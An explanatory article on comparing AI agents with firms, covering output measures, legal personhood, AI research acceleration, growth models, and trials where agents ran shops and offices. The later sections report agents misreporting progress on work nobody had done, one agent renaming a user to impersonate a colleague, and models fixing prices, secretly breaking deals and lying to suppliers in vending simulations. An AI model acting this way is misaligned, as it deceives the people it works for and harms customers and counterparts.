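# Whether AI agents should be treated as economic actors comparable to firms

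## What it means to compare an AI agent with a firm

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using tools such as a web browser, under general instructions and with little supervision. A firm is an organisation that produces goods or services by directing people and assets. People compare the two to convey how much work AI might come to do, or to work out how the law should treat AI agents. The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), where three of the company's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that within ten years AI systems might conceivably outdo experts in most fields and perform "as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations".

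The three used the corporation to convey the scale of what AI could do, and they argued that this scale made it dangerous. Their subject was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They argued that superintelligence would be more powerful than any earlier technology and might threaten human existence, so governments could not wait for harm before acting. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps through a joint project under major governments or an agreed yearly limit on the growth of capability. They also wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It could audit and restrict any AI project above some threshold of capability or computing power, while projects well below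 the threshold would need no licence and face no audit. Finally, they called for research into making superintelligence safe, which they described as an open question.

The proposal uses the corporation only as a unit of measurement and does not treat an AI system as a company. The proposed authority would inspect developers and would be modeled on nuclear energy oversight.

OpenAI's leaders have since kept to that conclusion. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) again asked for an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when necessary. They added that "entirely automating everything" was not a future they wanted. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed, no longer used a corporation as the point of comparison and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes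 relative to people.

Some readers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI thought the 2023 phrase was far too weak. One asked why the three had not written of thousands of years of scientific and economic progress arriving quickly, and suspected they feared nobody would take it seriously. Someone who had commented on the draft did not much like the corporation analogy either, but replied that large corporations are already very powerful and that most people find it wild to hear that software may soon match one. The commenter added that comparing the technology to nuclear weapons, as the text did, was not playing it down.

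The critics are right about superintelligence as the document defines it. A corporation consists of people, so its output can indicate the minimum that something far beyond AGI could produce, but not the maximum. Output figures also leave out the kind of work being done. A supermarket chain and a drug company can have the same sales, but only the drug company employs people who could design a new pathogen.

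### OpenAI's five levels

A year later OpenAI built the organisation into its own measure of progress. In July 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported, a spokesperson described five levels on the way to AGI that the company had shown its staff at a meeting. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them from a company document that Bloomberg had reproduced:

1. Chatbots, which hold a conversation.
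2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which take actions.
4. Innovators, which help with invention.
5. Organisations, which do the work of an organisation.

The last level has more than one wording. In the document that Axios cites, the AI does an organisation's work. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, quotes a fuller version in which such systems "function as entire entities", with strategic thinking and the adaptability to manage complex systems. The first wording concerns output and the second concerns conduct, so a system could meet one without meeting the other.

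In the fuller version, an agent at level three can spend several days taking actions for a user. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes systems that roughly fit this definition. By September 2026 they could, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still did the work that management does in a company, setting the priorities, judging which results to pursue and deciding whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. They kept these jobs even as OpenAI declared that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, marked the beginning of the "AGI era", as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that same week.

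### Output, conduct and legal treatment

Comparing an AI agent with a firm conflates three claims, each of which can be true while the other two are false. The first is that the agent produces as much as a firm. The second is that it behaves like a firm, setting prices, bargaining and responding to rivals. The third is that it deserves the legal treatment of a firm, so that it could own property and be sued in its own name.

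The first basis for comparison is output. A translation model could produce more pages in an hour than every translation bureau in the country does in a year, yet only translate the text it is given. It would not set prices or choose customers, and it is hard to see what anyone would gain from letting it hold a bank account.

Software can act like a firm without producing anything. Economists have set pricing algorithms to compete in simulated markets, and Hadfield and Koh report that independent algorithms kept prices above the competitive level, much as a cartel would. These algorithms neither made nor sold anything, and they were legally ordinary software.

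Legal personhood does not depend on how much economic activity an entity carries out. A dormant company with no staff and no sales is a legal person because somebody registered it. A legislature could give the same status to an AI agent that runs one vending machine, so that a customer it cheats has somebody to sue. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, similarly proposes an "A-corp", a fictional legal person to which the law would attribute the acts of many short-lived AI systems. The proposal addresses the difficulty of working out which system did what, which arises with small agents as well as large ones.

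The claims about output and conduct are factual, and measurement or experiment can settle them. The claim about law concerns which rule would work best, so no amount of output can establish it alone. A system that produces as much as a large corporation can arguably do as much damage, which is a reasonable argument for requiring somebody to pay for it. The argument supports legal status for the AI only if putting that duty on the system works better than putting it on the people who built or used it. Most of the disagreement about law is over whether it does.

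### The parts of a company

Suppose Ana and Ben start a business translating machine manuals. They could buy the translation, proofreading and layout from separate freelancers, negotiating each time. Instead they hire eight people, rent an office and tell the staff each morning what to do. Their business is a firm because it produces by directing people and assets instead of buying each step on the market. It does so largely because negotiating each step takes time and money.

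They then register the bureau as a limited company, which makes it a corporation. The law gives it legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. The bureau owns the computers and signs the lease. If half the staff leave and Ben sells his shares to a cousin, the lease still binds the same company. *How to Count AIs* emphasizes that the law treats a corporation as a single actor even though its capital, shareholders, managers and employees keep changing.

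Registration also brings limited liability, the rule that owners lose at most what they invested when the company cannot pay. Suppose Ana and Ben each invested €50,000 in the bureau. A mistranslated safety instruction wrecks a customer's factory line, and a court awards the customer €2 million, but the bureau has only €300,000. Ana and Ben lose their stakes but keep their houses, and the customer bears the remaining €1.7 million.

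Companies usually have both legal personality and limited liability, but the law can grant one without the other. Some legal systems allow companies whose owners remain liable for all the company's debts. A law that let an AI agent be sued in its own name would therefore not settle who bears the loss when the agent runs out of money.

In a good year customers pay the bureau €900,000. It spends €600,000 on wages, €170,000 on rent, software and other supplies, and €40,000 on interest and tax. The remaining €90,000 goes to Ana and Ben, who are the residual claimants, meaning that they keep whatever is left after all costs are paid. In a bad year their income is the first to fall. This is why owners care more than anyone else in the firm about avoiding waste, such as heating the office over the weekend.

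A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. When the sales manager signs a contract with a pump manufacturer, the bureau is the principal and the manager is its agent. Lawyers and economists use "agent" for someone who acts for another, while computer scientists use it for any system that acts. An AI agent working for the bureau is an agent in the computer scientist's sense, and an economist would also call it the bureau's agent. It is harder to say whether it is an agent in law, because the law of agency developed around people.

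If Ana and Ben replaced their eight employees with AI agents, the bureau would still be a firm and a corporation, and they would still keep what is left over. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives a similar example of a founder who engages a team of AI agents instead of the usual small staff. For the AI to replace the firm's management as well as its staff, Ana and Ben would have to hand over their own decisions too. The bureau would then be an AI-run company, a form that some draft laws already provide for. Even then, the €90,000 would go to someone other than the AI, because at present an AI cannot receive it.

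### How an agent works, and how a group of them does

An AI agent is built around a language model. The model's developer first trains it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then adjusts it to give better answers, using human ratings or a set of written principles. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a step, such as a web search or a command, and the program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit.

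OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025 and Codex in May. Operator used a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, and Codex handles multi-step programming tasks. Developers have much broader instructions in mind. Hadfield and Koh quote one that Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's head of AI, proposed as a test in 2023: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Besides computing, a system would have to find suppliers, attract buyers and pay people.

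A group of agents is many running copies of one or more models working on a common task. If the bureau has to translate a 600-page manual into Polish by Friday, one copy can split it into chapters, start ten more copies and give each a chapter and a glossary. Another copy checks that "valve" is translated the same way throughout, and the first assembles the result. The bureau is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to work. An extra copy needs computing time but no hiring or training, and it disappears when the job is done.

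Twelve running copies of one AI model can be counted as twelve agents or as one, depending on whether we count copies or models. This question never comes up with employees, because each has a body and a name. Copies also tend to share their mistakes. If ten of them are working as translators and the model misreads a technical term, all ten may misread it, whereas ten people might have caught one another's errors.

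The bureau, as principal, also faces a problem that Hadfield and Koh compare to incomplete contracts. A developer cannot write a training objective that covers every eventuality, just as nobody can write a contract that does. So although AI agents are optimisers, they write, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Ana's instructions to her human staff are incomplete too, but people fill the gaps from norms they share with her, and it is uncertain how far an AI agent does the same.

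### A tool or a party to the deal

Hadfield and Koh observe that economists have largely studied AI as a tool that firms use in production, asking who adopts it and how it affects jobs and growth. In the textbook model, a firm's output depends on its capital K and its labour L, written Y = F(K, L). The firm chooses K and L to maximise profit, given the price of its product, the wage and the cost of capital. AI can enter this model as more K, a substitute for L, or a better F, but in each case the firm makes the decisions, not the AI.

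In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) gives the broadest version of this view. AI is capital because firms invest in building it and then use it in production, though it is unusual capital because the first copy costs a great deal and later ones very little. It is also "synthetic labor" because it does cognitive work that people used to do, without tiring and in many places at once. Zeytoon-Nejad also classifies AI as infrastructure, like the electricity grid, as a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine, and as an emerging economic institution.

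The idea of synthetic labour is similar, but it compares an AI agent with a worker rather than a firm. A human worker is an input to production who can also bargain, by asking for more money or leaving. When a translation bureau pays for an AI translator, the fee goes to the developer, and the translator has no wage to negotiate. *The future of the firm*, an essay by Asirvatham and Mokski, two OpenAI employees writing in their own names, also places AI inside the company, where it enters the organisation chart "beneath, beside, and between us".

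In the other view, the AI agent is a party to transactions. It has an objective, which may differ from its principal's, and it faces prices and people who respond to what it does. Economists then need the theory of bargaining and games, in which each side's best move depends on the other's, because profit maximisation by a single owner no longer describes the situation. A tool's error harms its owner, and a buyer's error can also move a price. Hadfield and Koh point out that if many AI buyers err in the same direction, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

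An agent can be a party in this economic sense without having any legal status. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for payment and identity systems built for machines, lists things a person can do but an AI agent cannot do by itself: open a bank account, own property, enter a contract and be held liable. Placing the agent inside a shell company or a trust avoids some of these limits, but the arrangement still depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

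The same software can act as a tool and as something closer to a firm in one afternoon. While it translates the pump manual for Ana, it is a tool, and the textbook equation describes it well enough. When she tells it to find a print shop and negotiate a lower price, it has to deal with another party, who may bluff, refuse or walk away.

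## How AI output can be measured against a large corporation's

A company's accounts contain several measures of its output. Revenue is what customers pay. Value added is revenue minus what the company buys from other businesses, so it leaves out the suppliers' work. Profit is what remains for the owners. People who compare AI with a workforce often use the hours of human work that the system replaces, a measure that doesn't appear in company accounts. These measures can give very different answers for the same AI system.

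In its good year, Ana and Ben's translation bureau had value added of €730,000 (sales of €900,000 minus purchases of €170,000). Suppose the bureau replaces its eight employees, who each worked 1,800 hours a year, with AI agents that a developer provides for €60,000 a year. At first customers keep paying the old prices. Then every rival buys the same agents, and competition cuts the bureau's sales to €300,000 for the same number of manuals. For simplicity, interest and tax stay at €40,000.

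| | Eight employees | AI agents, old prices | AI agents, new prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €900,000 | €900,000 | €300,000 |
| Bought from other businesses | €170,000 | €230,000 | €230,000 |
| Value added | €730,000 | €670,000 | €70,000 |
| Wages | €600,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Profit | €90,000 | €630,000 | €30,000 |
| Human hours replaced | 0 | 14,400 | 14,400 |

The agents translate as much after the price cut as before it, so their output measured in hours is unchanged. Their performance measured in profit looks strong at first and then disappointing. Value added ends up about 90% lower than it was with human staff, although customers still receive every manual they received before. Those customers now pay €600,000 less, a gain that will not appear in the accounts of either the bureau or the developer.

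Value added is still the best of the four for a comparison with a corporation. Revenue overstates the size of supermarkets, which pay most of it to suppliers, and profit depends heavily on how much competition a company faces. But value added is awkward for AI developers because it depends on who owns the chips. A developer that rents computing power subtracts the rent, while one that owns its data centres subtracts the electricity but, under the usual gross measure, not the wear on the chips. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

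### Counting in working hours

Nobody publishes financial accounts for an AI system, so most comparisons count working time. If a company ran 100,000 copies of an agent around the clock for a 168-hour week, the copies would run for 16.8 million hours in total, as many as 420,000 people working forty hours each.

That figure assumes that every copy always has work, runs at human speed, produces only useful output and needs no supervision. The table below replaces those assumptions one at a time. The inputs in every row except the first are invented for illustration.

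| Adjustment | Assumption | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 copies, 168 hours a week | 420,000 |
| Idle time | Copies have work half the time | 210,000 |
| Speed | Four times a person's | 840,000 |
| Quality | Half the work is usable | 420,000 |
| Checking | One human hour per four usable hours | 315,000 |

People disagree most about the assumption of how fast AI copies would work. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

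Raising the speed in the table from 4 to 50 lifts the final figure from 315,000 workers to 3.9 million. It also raises the number of human checkers from 105,000 to 1.3 million, which is more than half the staff of the world's largest employer. High speed is fully useful only where people can trust the work without reading it, or where a computer can check it.

Even the human speed used as a unit for measuring AI speed is uncertain. AI 2027 equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which puts human thought at 10 words a second, or 600 a minute. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, uses about 380 words a minute, which would make the same AI nearly 80 times as fast as a person.

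Epoch AI counts tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and calculates in four steps how many equal a day of human work. This avoids guessing the number of copies.

1. OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors for running its models. At an assumed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, GPT-5 could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from ChatGPT's traffic came to about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.
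2. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion by that number gives 80 million workers.
3. GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person for the same job. In software tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, the model used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A working day then costs 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the total falls to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.
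4. Combining the two conversions gives a median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The result depends mainly on how tokens are converted into human work. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that there were only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI alone several months earlier. The post assumes that an AI worker produces 57.6 million tokens a month, or close to 3 million per working day, which is 12 times the figure in Epoch AI's conversion based on thinking speed. An older method divides the available computing power by a guess at how much the human brain uses. Epoch AI shows that this method would give OpenAI about 100,000 workers.

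The world's largest employer, Walmart, has 2.1 million staff. Epoch AI's median estimate of seven million digital workers is more than three times that, while the bottom of its interval is less than a fifth of Walmart's staff. The estimate covers only tasks that the models could already do, such as drafting letters to suppliers, and excludes physical work such as unloading lorries.

### What the work is worth

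Walmart reported revenue of $681 billion for the year to January 2025 and spent about $512 billion on the goods it sold, a difference of $169 billion. Its value added was somewhat lower because it also bought electricity, advertising and repairs from other businesses.

Seven million people working 2,000 hours a year work a total of 14 billion hours. Epoch AI notes that a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that GPT-5 could do for $1 to $10. At the human rate for debugging, 14 billion hours would be worth $700 billion to $1.4 trillion a year, at least four times Walmart's value added. At the AI rate, they would be worth $14 billion to $140 billion, which may well be less than Walmart's value added.

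The AI price is closer to what the market would pay. Anyone who can rent the same model can offer the same hour of debugging, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, as it did for the bureau. A developer with no close rival could charge more, but revenue suggests developers have not been able to charge anything like a human wage for most of what their models do. The personal blog puts the annual revenue of the large AI providers at about $90 billion in early 2026, including about $25 billion for OpenAI. Many of OpenAI's tokens also go to people who pay nothing and may be using them for low-value tasks, such as getting a recipe.

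Cheap work can still produce large revenues if customers buy much more of it. Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, makes this argument in *The Work Now Within Reach*, reasoning that when specialist work costs less, a business can fix processes that were never worth a specialist's time. If the price of an hour falls from $75 to $5, customers must buy 15 times as many hours for spending to hold steady. That is plausible for software, because companies have long lists of things they would like to fix, but much less plausible for a bakery's annual accounts, because the bakery needs only one set a year.

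### Bottlenecks

The other correction concerns tasks that depend on each other. A manual is no use to a customer until somebody has translated and checked it. Suppose an employee of the bureau spends an hour translating each chapter and another hour checking it, and AI makes translation ten times faster. A chapter now takes 66 minutes instead of 120, so output rises by a factor of about 1.8. Even if translation became instantaneous, checking would still take an hour per chapter, so output could at most double.

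Economists describe such cases with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [w·x^ρ + (1 − w)·z^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is output, x is the amount of the task that AI does, z is the amount of the task that people do, and w is the weight of the AI task, equal to its initial share of total costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. When σ is zero, the tasks work only in fixed proportions. When σ is 1 or more, output can grow without limit even if people do no more than before.

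When ρ = −1, which makes σ = 0.5, the function becomes the weighted harmonic mean, Y = 1/[w/x + (1 − w)/z]. The bureau's employee fits this case with w = 0.5. If x and z are both 1, output is 1, and as the AI task x grows without limit, output approaches 2. If the AI task has 90% of the weight, the ceiling is 10. For any σ below 1, the ceiling is (1/(1 − w)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

| Weight of the AI task | Highest output if σ = 0.5 | Highest output if σ = 0.25 |
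|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.6 times |
| 100% | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The price of a task depends on where the bottleneck is. Before the employee had AI, translation took half her time. With AI, translation is ten times faster and takes 6 minutes out of 66, or 9%. In the production function, the automated task's share of the value of output also falls from 50% to 9%. The value of the task falls by two thirds even though ten times as much of it is available, and most of the money goes to the checking. Multiplying the hours of AI translation by a translator's wage would not account for this fall in value.

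*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides direct evidence on σ for software. The economists combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared matched developers before and after they took up successive generations of tools. Autocomplete raised the number of code changes by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the cumulative rise to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, meaning versions put out for others to use, by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the economists found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

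The estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI and human effort is 0.25, as shown in the table's right-hand column. Total use may also have stayed flat because people have only so many hours to spend on apps. The estimate describes how developers worked in the first years of these tools, and firms usually get better at substituting one input for another after they have had time to reorganise. So 0.25 may be too low for the longer run, though σ would have to reach 1 for the ceiling on output to disappear.

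### Measurements from inside the laboratories

AI developers are their own heaviest users, and several have measured the share of their research that agents now do. In August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an agent running) for every human workday. Until June, it had used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

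The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, so it does not show that they do three quarters of the research. An agent that spends six hours on a bug that a person would fix in two adds six hours to the total. If half of the running time produced usable work at human speed, agents would add about one and a half workdays per human workday, before anyone checked the results.

OpenAI also reports that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI itself makes the weak-link argument. It expects research as a whole to speed up less than these figures might suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

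Google DeepMind was more sceptical in October. Its safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI had produced 91.3% of code changes inside the company by September, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But only 11.9% of requests to merge new code counted as fully autonomous, meaning an agent completed them with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the rest, people set the direction, corrected the agent or rewrote part of the code.

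The 88.1% figure shows that a person was still present for most changes, and that person's time limits how many changes the company can make. It doesn't measure how much of the work people did, because a researcher who typed three short corrections counts the same as one who rewrote a module by hand.

In a November interview described in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models, though he did not claim that the process ran by itself. His account is hard to reconcile fully with the October finding. A good deal may have changed in a few weeks, or AI may have improved the models without making research as a whole noticeably faster. The October finding deserves more weight because it came with internal data.

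For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small outside team examined Anthropic for 11 weeks, using internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

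A doubling is consistent with both sides of the argument about bottlenecks. If AI takes over half the work and the other half goes no faster, the harmonic mean limits the overall speedup to a doubling. A doubling could also be the early part of a much larger acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year. But people still direct the research across the industry, as they do at OpenAI, according to *Technical primer*, a November guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

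### Estimates for the whole economy

Economists who apply this reasoning to whole economies reach very different conclusions. Hadfield and Koh cite two of the best-known works, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates that AI will raise productivity by 0.66% over ten years, which Acemoglu regards as an upper bound. The estimate multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. About 20% of American work is exposed to AI, and firms could profitably automate 23% of that within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. The average saving, about 14.4% of the cost of a task, comes from experiments with early AI tools, most of which helped people write or answer customers. Those experiments did not cover agents that can finish a day's programming, so the inputs now look much too low, even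 if the method is sound.

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and consider scenarios in which machines automate increasingly complex ones. If there is a limit to the complexity of tasks people can do, machines eventually learn to do them all, and wages collapse. If there are always more complex tasks for people to do, and automation is slow enough, wages can rise indefinitely.

The economist Charles Jones has done most to develop the argument about weak links, the steps that hold back everything else. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises this work. Aghion and colleagues found in 2017 that AI could in principle produce ideas fast enough to make growth explosive, but that the sectors hardest to improve would limit it. Jones and Tonetti found something similar in a 2026 model where AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. Human labour, which improves slowly, still limits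 growth in their model because tasks are poor substitutes for one another (the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1). *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model in which growth becomes explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

Ege Erdil has argued the other side as a co-author of *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). The paper finds that growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks, and it puts the chance of such growth this century at about even if automation becomes nearly complete. It replies that for the weak-link argument to hold, σ might have to be lower than the values economists usually find between capital and labour. It adds that bottlenecks may not last, since keeping people in their jobs by law could mean forgoing enormous gains. Demirer and colleagues' figure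 of 0.25 partly answers the first point, at least for software today. The second is harder to answer because legislatures have never had to decide whether to forgo gains that large.

Both sides use much the same production function but disagree about the bottom row of the table, where no tasks remain that only people can do. At σ = 0.25, going from 90% to 99% automation roughly doubles the ceiling on output, and going from 99% to 100% removes it. The tools for modeling this are still rough. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and growth, represents the relation between human and AI work with a single fixed value of ρ, although according to its documentation the real pattern is likely to be more complex and to change over time.

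### What would meet the 2023 claim

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders claimed that within ten years AI systems would match the output of one of the largest corporations. Whether AI causes explosive growth matters little for this claim, because even the largest corporation is a small part of the world economy. Acemoglu's 0.66%, the best-known sceptical estimate, comes to roughly $200 billion a year in an American economy of about $30 trillion, which is more than Walmart's value added. So if "AI systems" means all the AI in use, even this estimate implies that AI will match one of the largest corporations in about 2033.

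That reading makes the claim almost trivial, since all the world's lorries together also outproduce any one company. The wording is also loose because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called the outcome "conceivable", so they would not strictly be wrong if it had not happened by May 2033.

A more demanding test would require a group of agents run by one organisation to add as much value in a full year as a leading corporation did in 2023, not counting the contribution of the people who direct and check the agents' work. For a company like Walmart, that means well over $100 billion. No group of agents is known to have come close. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the two highest-ranked, real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

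The claim may already have come true in 2025 if output is counted in hours, Epoch AI's median is right, and one accepts a count that leaves out everything the models cannot do. It could still fail when output is counted in money, even after agents had taken over all the desk work of a large corporation, because prices might fall as far as they did for the bureau. The fairest remedy is to value the agents' work at 2023 prices, just as statisticians use a fixed year's prices to separate growth from inflation. At those prices, the bureau with AI agents still produces €900,000 of translation a year, whatever its customers now pay.

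## What happened when AI agents ran businesses and large projects

Since 2024, researchers, companies and one journalist have tested whether AI agents can run businesses and large projects by putting them in charge of shops, offices, freelance contracts and mathematical projects. The results have varied. In 2026, a few dozen agents wrote 13 million lines of computer-checked mathematics in 11 days, while an agent running a single shop in San Francisco ordered too many candles. The best explanation for the difference is that agents do better when their work is easy to check, though this does not fit every case.

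### Early attempts

In December 2024, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere released TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a small software company. Agents attempt 175 office tasks by browsing internal websites, writing code and messaging colleagues, whose replies come from another language model. The best agent completed 24% of the tasks. Agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial tasks that most people would find easier. One agent could not find the colleague it needed in the chat program, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's.

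In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up whose executives and employees were nearly all AI agents. The agents reported progress on work that nobody had done. When Ratliff joked about a company retreat, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up the credit that paid for them to run. They eventually produced a working web app, after a lot of prompting.

Both trials used models that are now far out of date. A newer, similar benchmark, ORGWorld, puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their duties change and they have to follow company rules. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model, completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). But 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. The two benchmarks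 measure different things, so the difference between 24% and 69.6% doesn't show how fast agents improved. The spread between models is more informative, because a business that picked a model from the middle of the list would still get an unreliable one.

### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests how agents handle business, released Vending-Bench in February 2025. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and has to find suppliers by email, order stock, set prices and collect the cash. Each decision is easy, but it is hard to keep making sensible ones for months. The better models usually made money, but every model failed in some runs. In one failed run, the agent wrongly believed it had closed the business. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a crime.

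The second version lasts a full simulated year and, according to Epoch AI, adds late deliveries and suppliers who try to exploit the agent. The score is the average over five runs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 the following February. Both finished well above the starting balance, but Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000, by making $206 a day for 302 days.

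Andon Labs also runs a version in which several models operate competing machines and can email one another. In July 2026 it tested Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating prices once they learned their machines would be on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished first, with an average balance of $11,182. According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), it agreed to fix prices while secretly lowering its own, broke 11 agreements in total, and lied to its suppliers.

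Breaking a price-fixing agreement is less damning than it sounds, because such agreements hurt customers and competition law is meant to encourage sellers to break them. In a real market, the serious misconduct would be agreeing to fix prices and lying to suppliers. The pricing algorithms in economists' simulated markets kept prices up without communicating, whereas these models negotiated in writing, which would at least leave evidence for investigators.

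Claude Fable 5 behaved similarly to Opus 5. Distill Intelligence, a site that aggregates company news, reports that it formed price-fixing cartels in most of its Vending-Bench runs and still earned less than expected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives its best result at high effort rather than at the maximum setting, which uses more computation.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to real markets. Andon Labs told agents in the benchmark to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, which many human players would also take as permission to lie in a game. Models sometimes show signs of realising that the customers are not real. But the owner of a real business who tells an agent to maximise profit gives it much the same instruction, and the agent may be just as unsure whether the customers exist.

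### The shop in Anthropic's office

Project Vend moved the experiment to real customers. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, stackable baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with suppliers. Customers wrote to it in the office chat program, and people from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

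Claudius lost money. When an employee offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their cost. It also claimed to be a person during what The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* calls an identity crisis.

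Andon Labs reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. The agents used their tools well and handled small tasks, but they planned badly and regularly put pleasing customers ahead of earning money. One agent sold credits at its happy-hour price, which in effect meant borrowing from customers on terrible terms, because they paid early and got the reduced price later.

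For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius a customer database, better stock records and a web browser. It also added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared across all the locations.

Anthropic also tried giving Claudius a boss, a second agent that acted as chief executive, set targets and ruled on discounts. The boss approved far more concessions than it refused, and the two agents sometimes exchanged messages about eternal transcendence through the night. The boss added little, which is unsurprising because it ran on the same kind of model as Claudius and was about as easy to persuade. Requiring Claudius to look up an item's price and delivery time before quoting helped more. Quotes rose and customers waited longer, but the shop stopped promising things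 it could not deliver at a profit.

The agents kept making legal mistakes. They were keen on a contract to buy onions later at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that the United States has banned trade in onion futures since 1958. Customers who tried hard could still manipulate the system. Around the same time, Anthropic lent a machine to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Reporters there forged board documents, persuaded the agent to give away its stock and left it more than $1,000 in debt.

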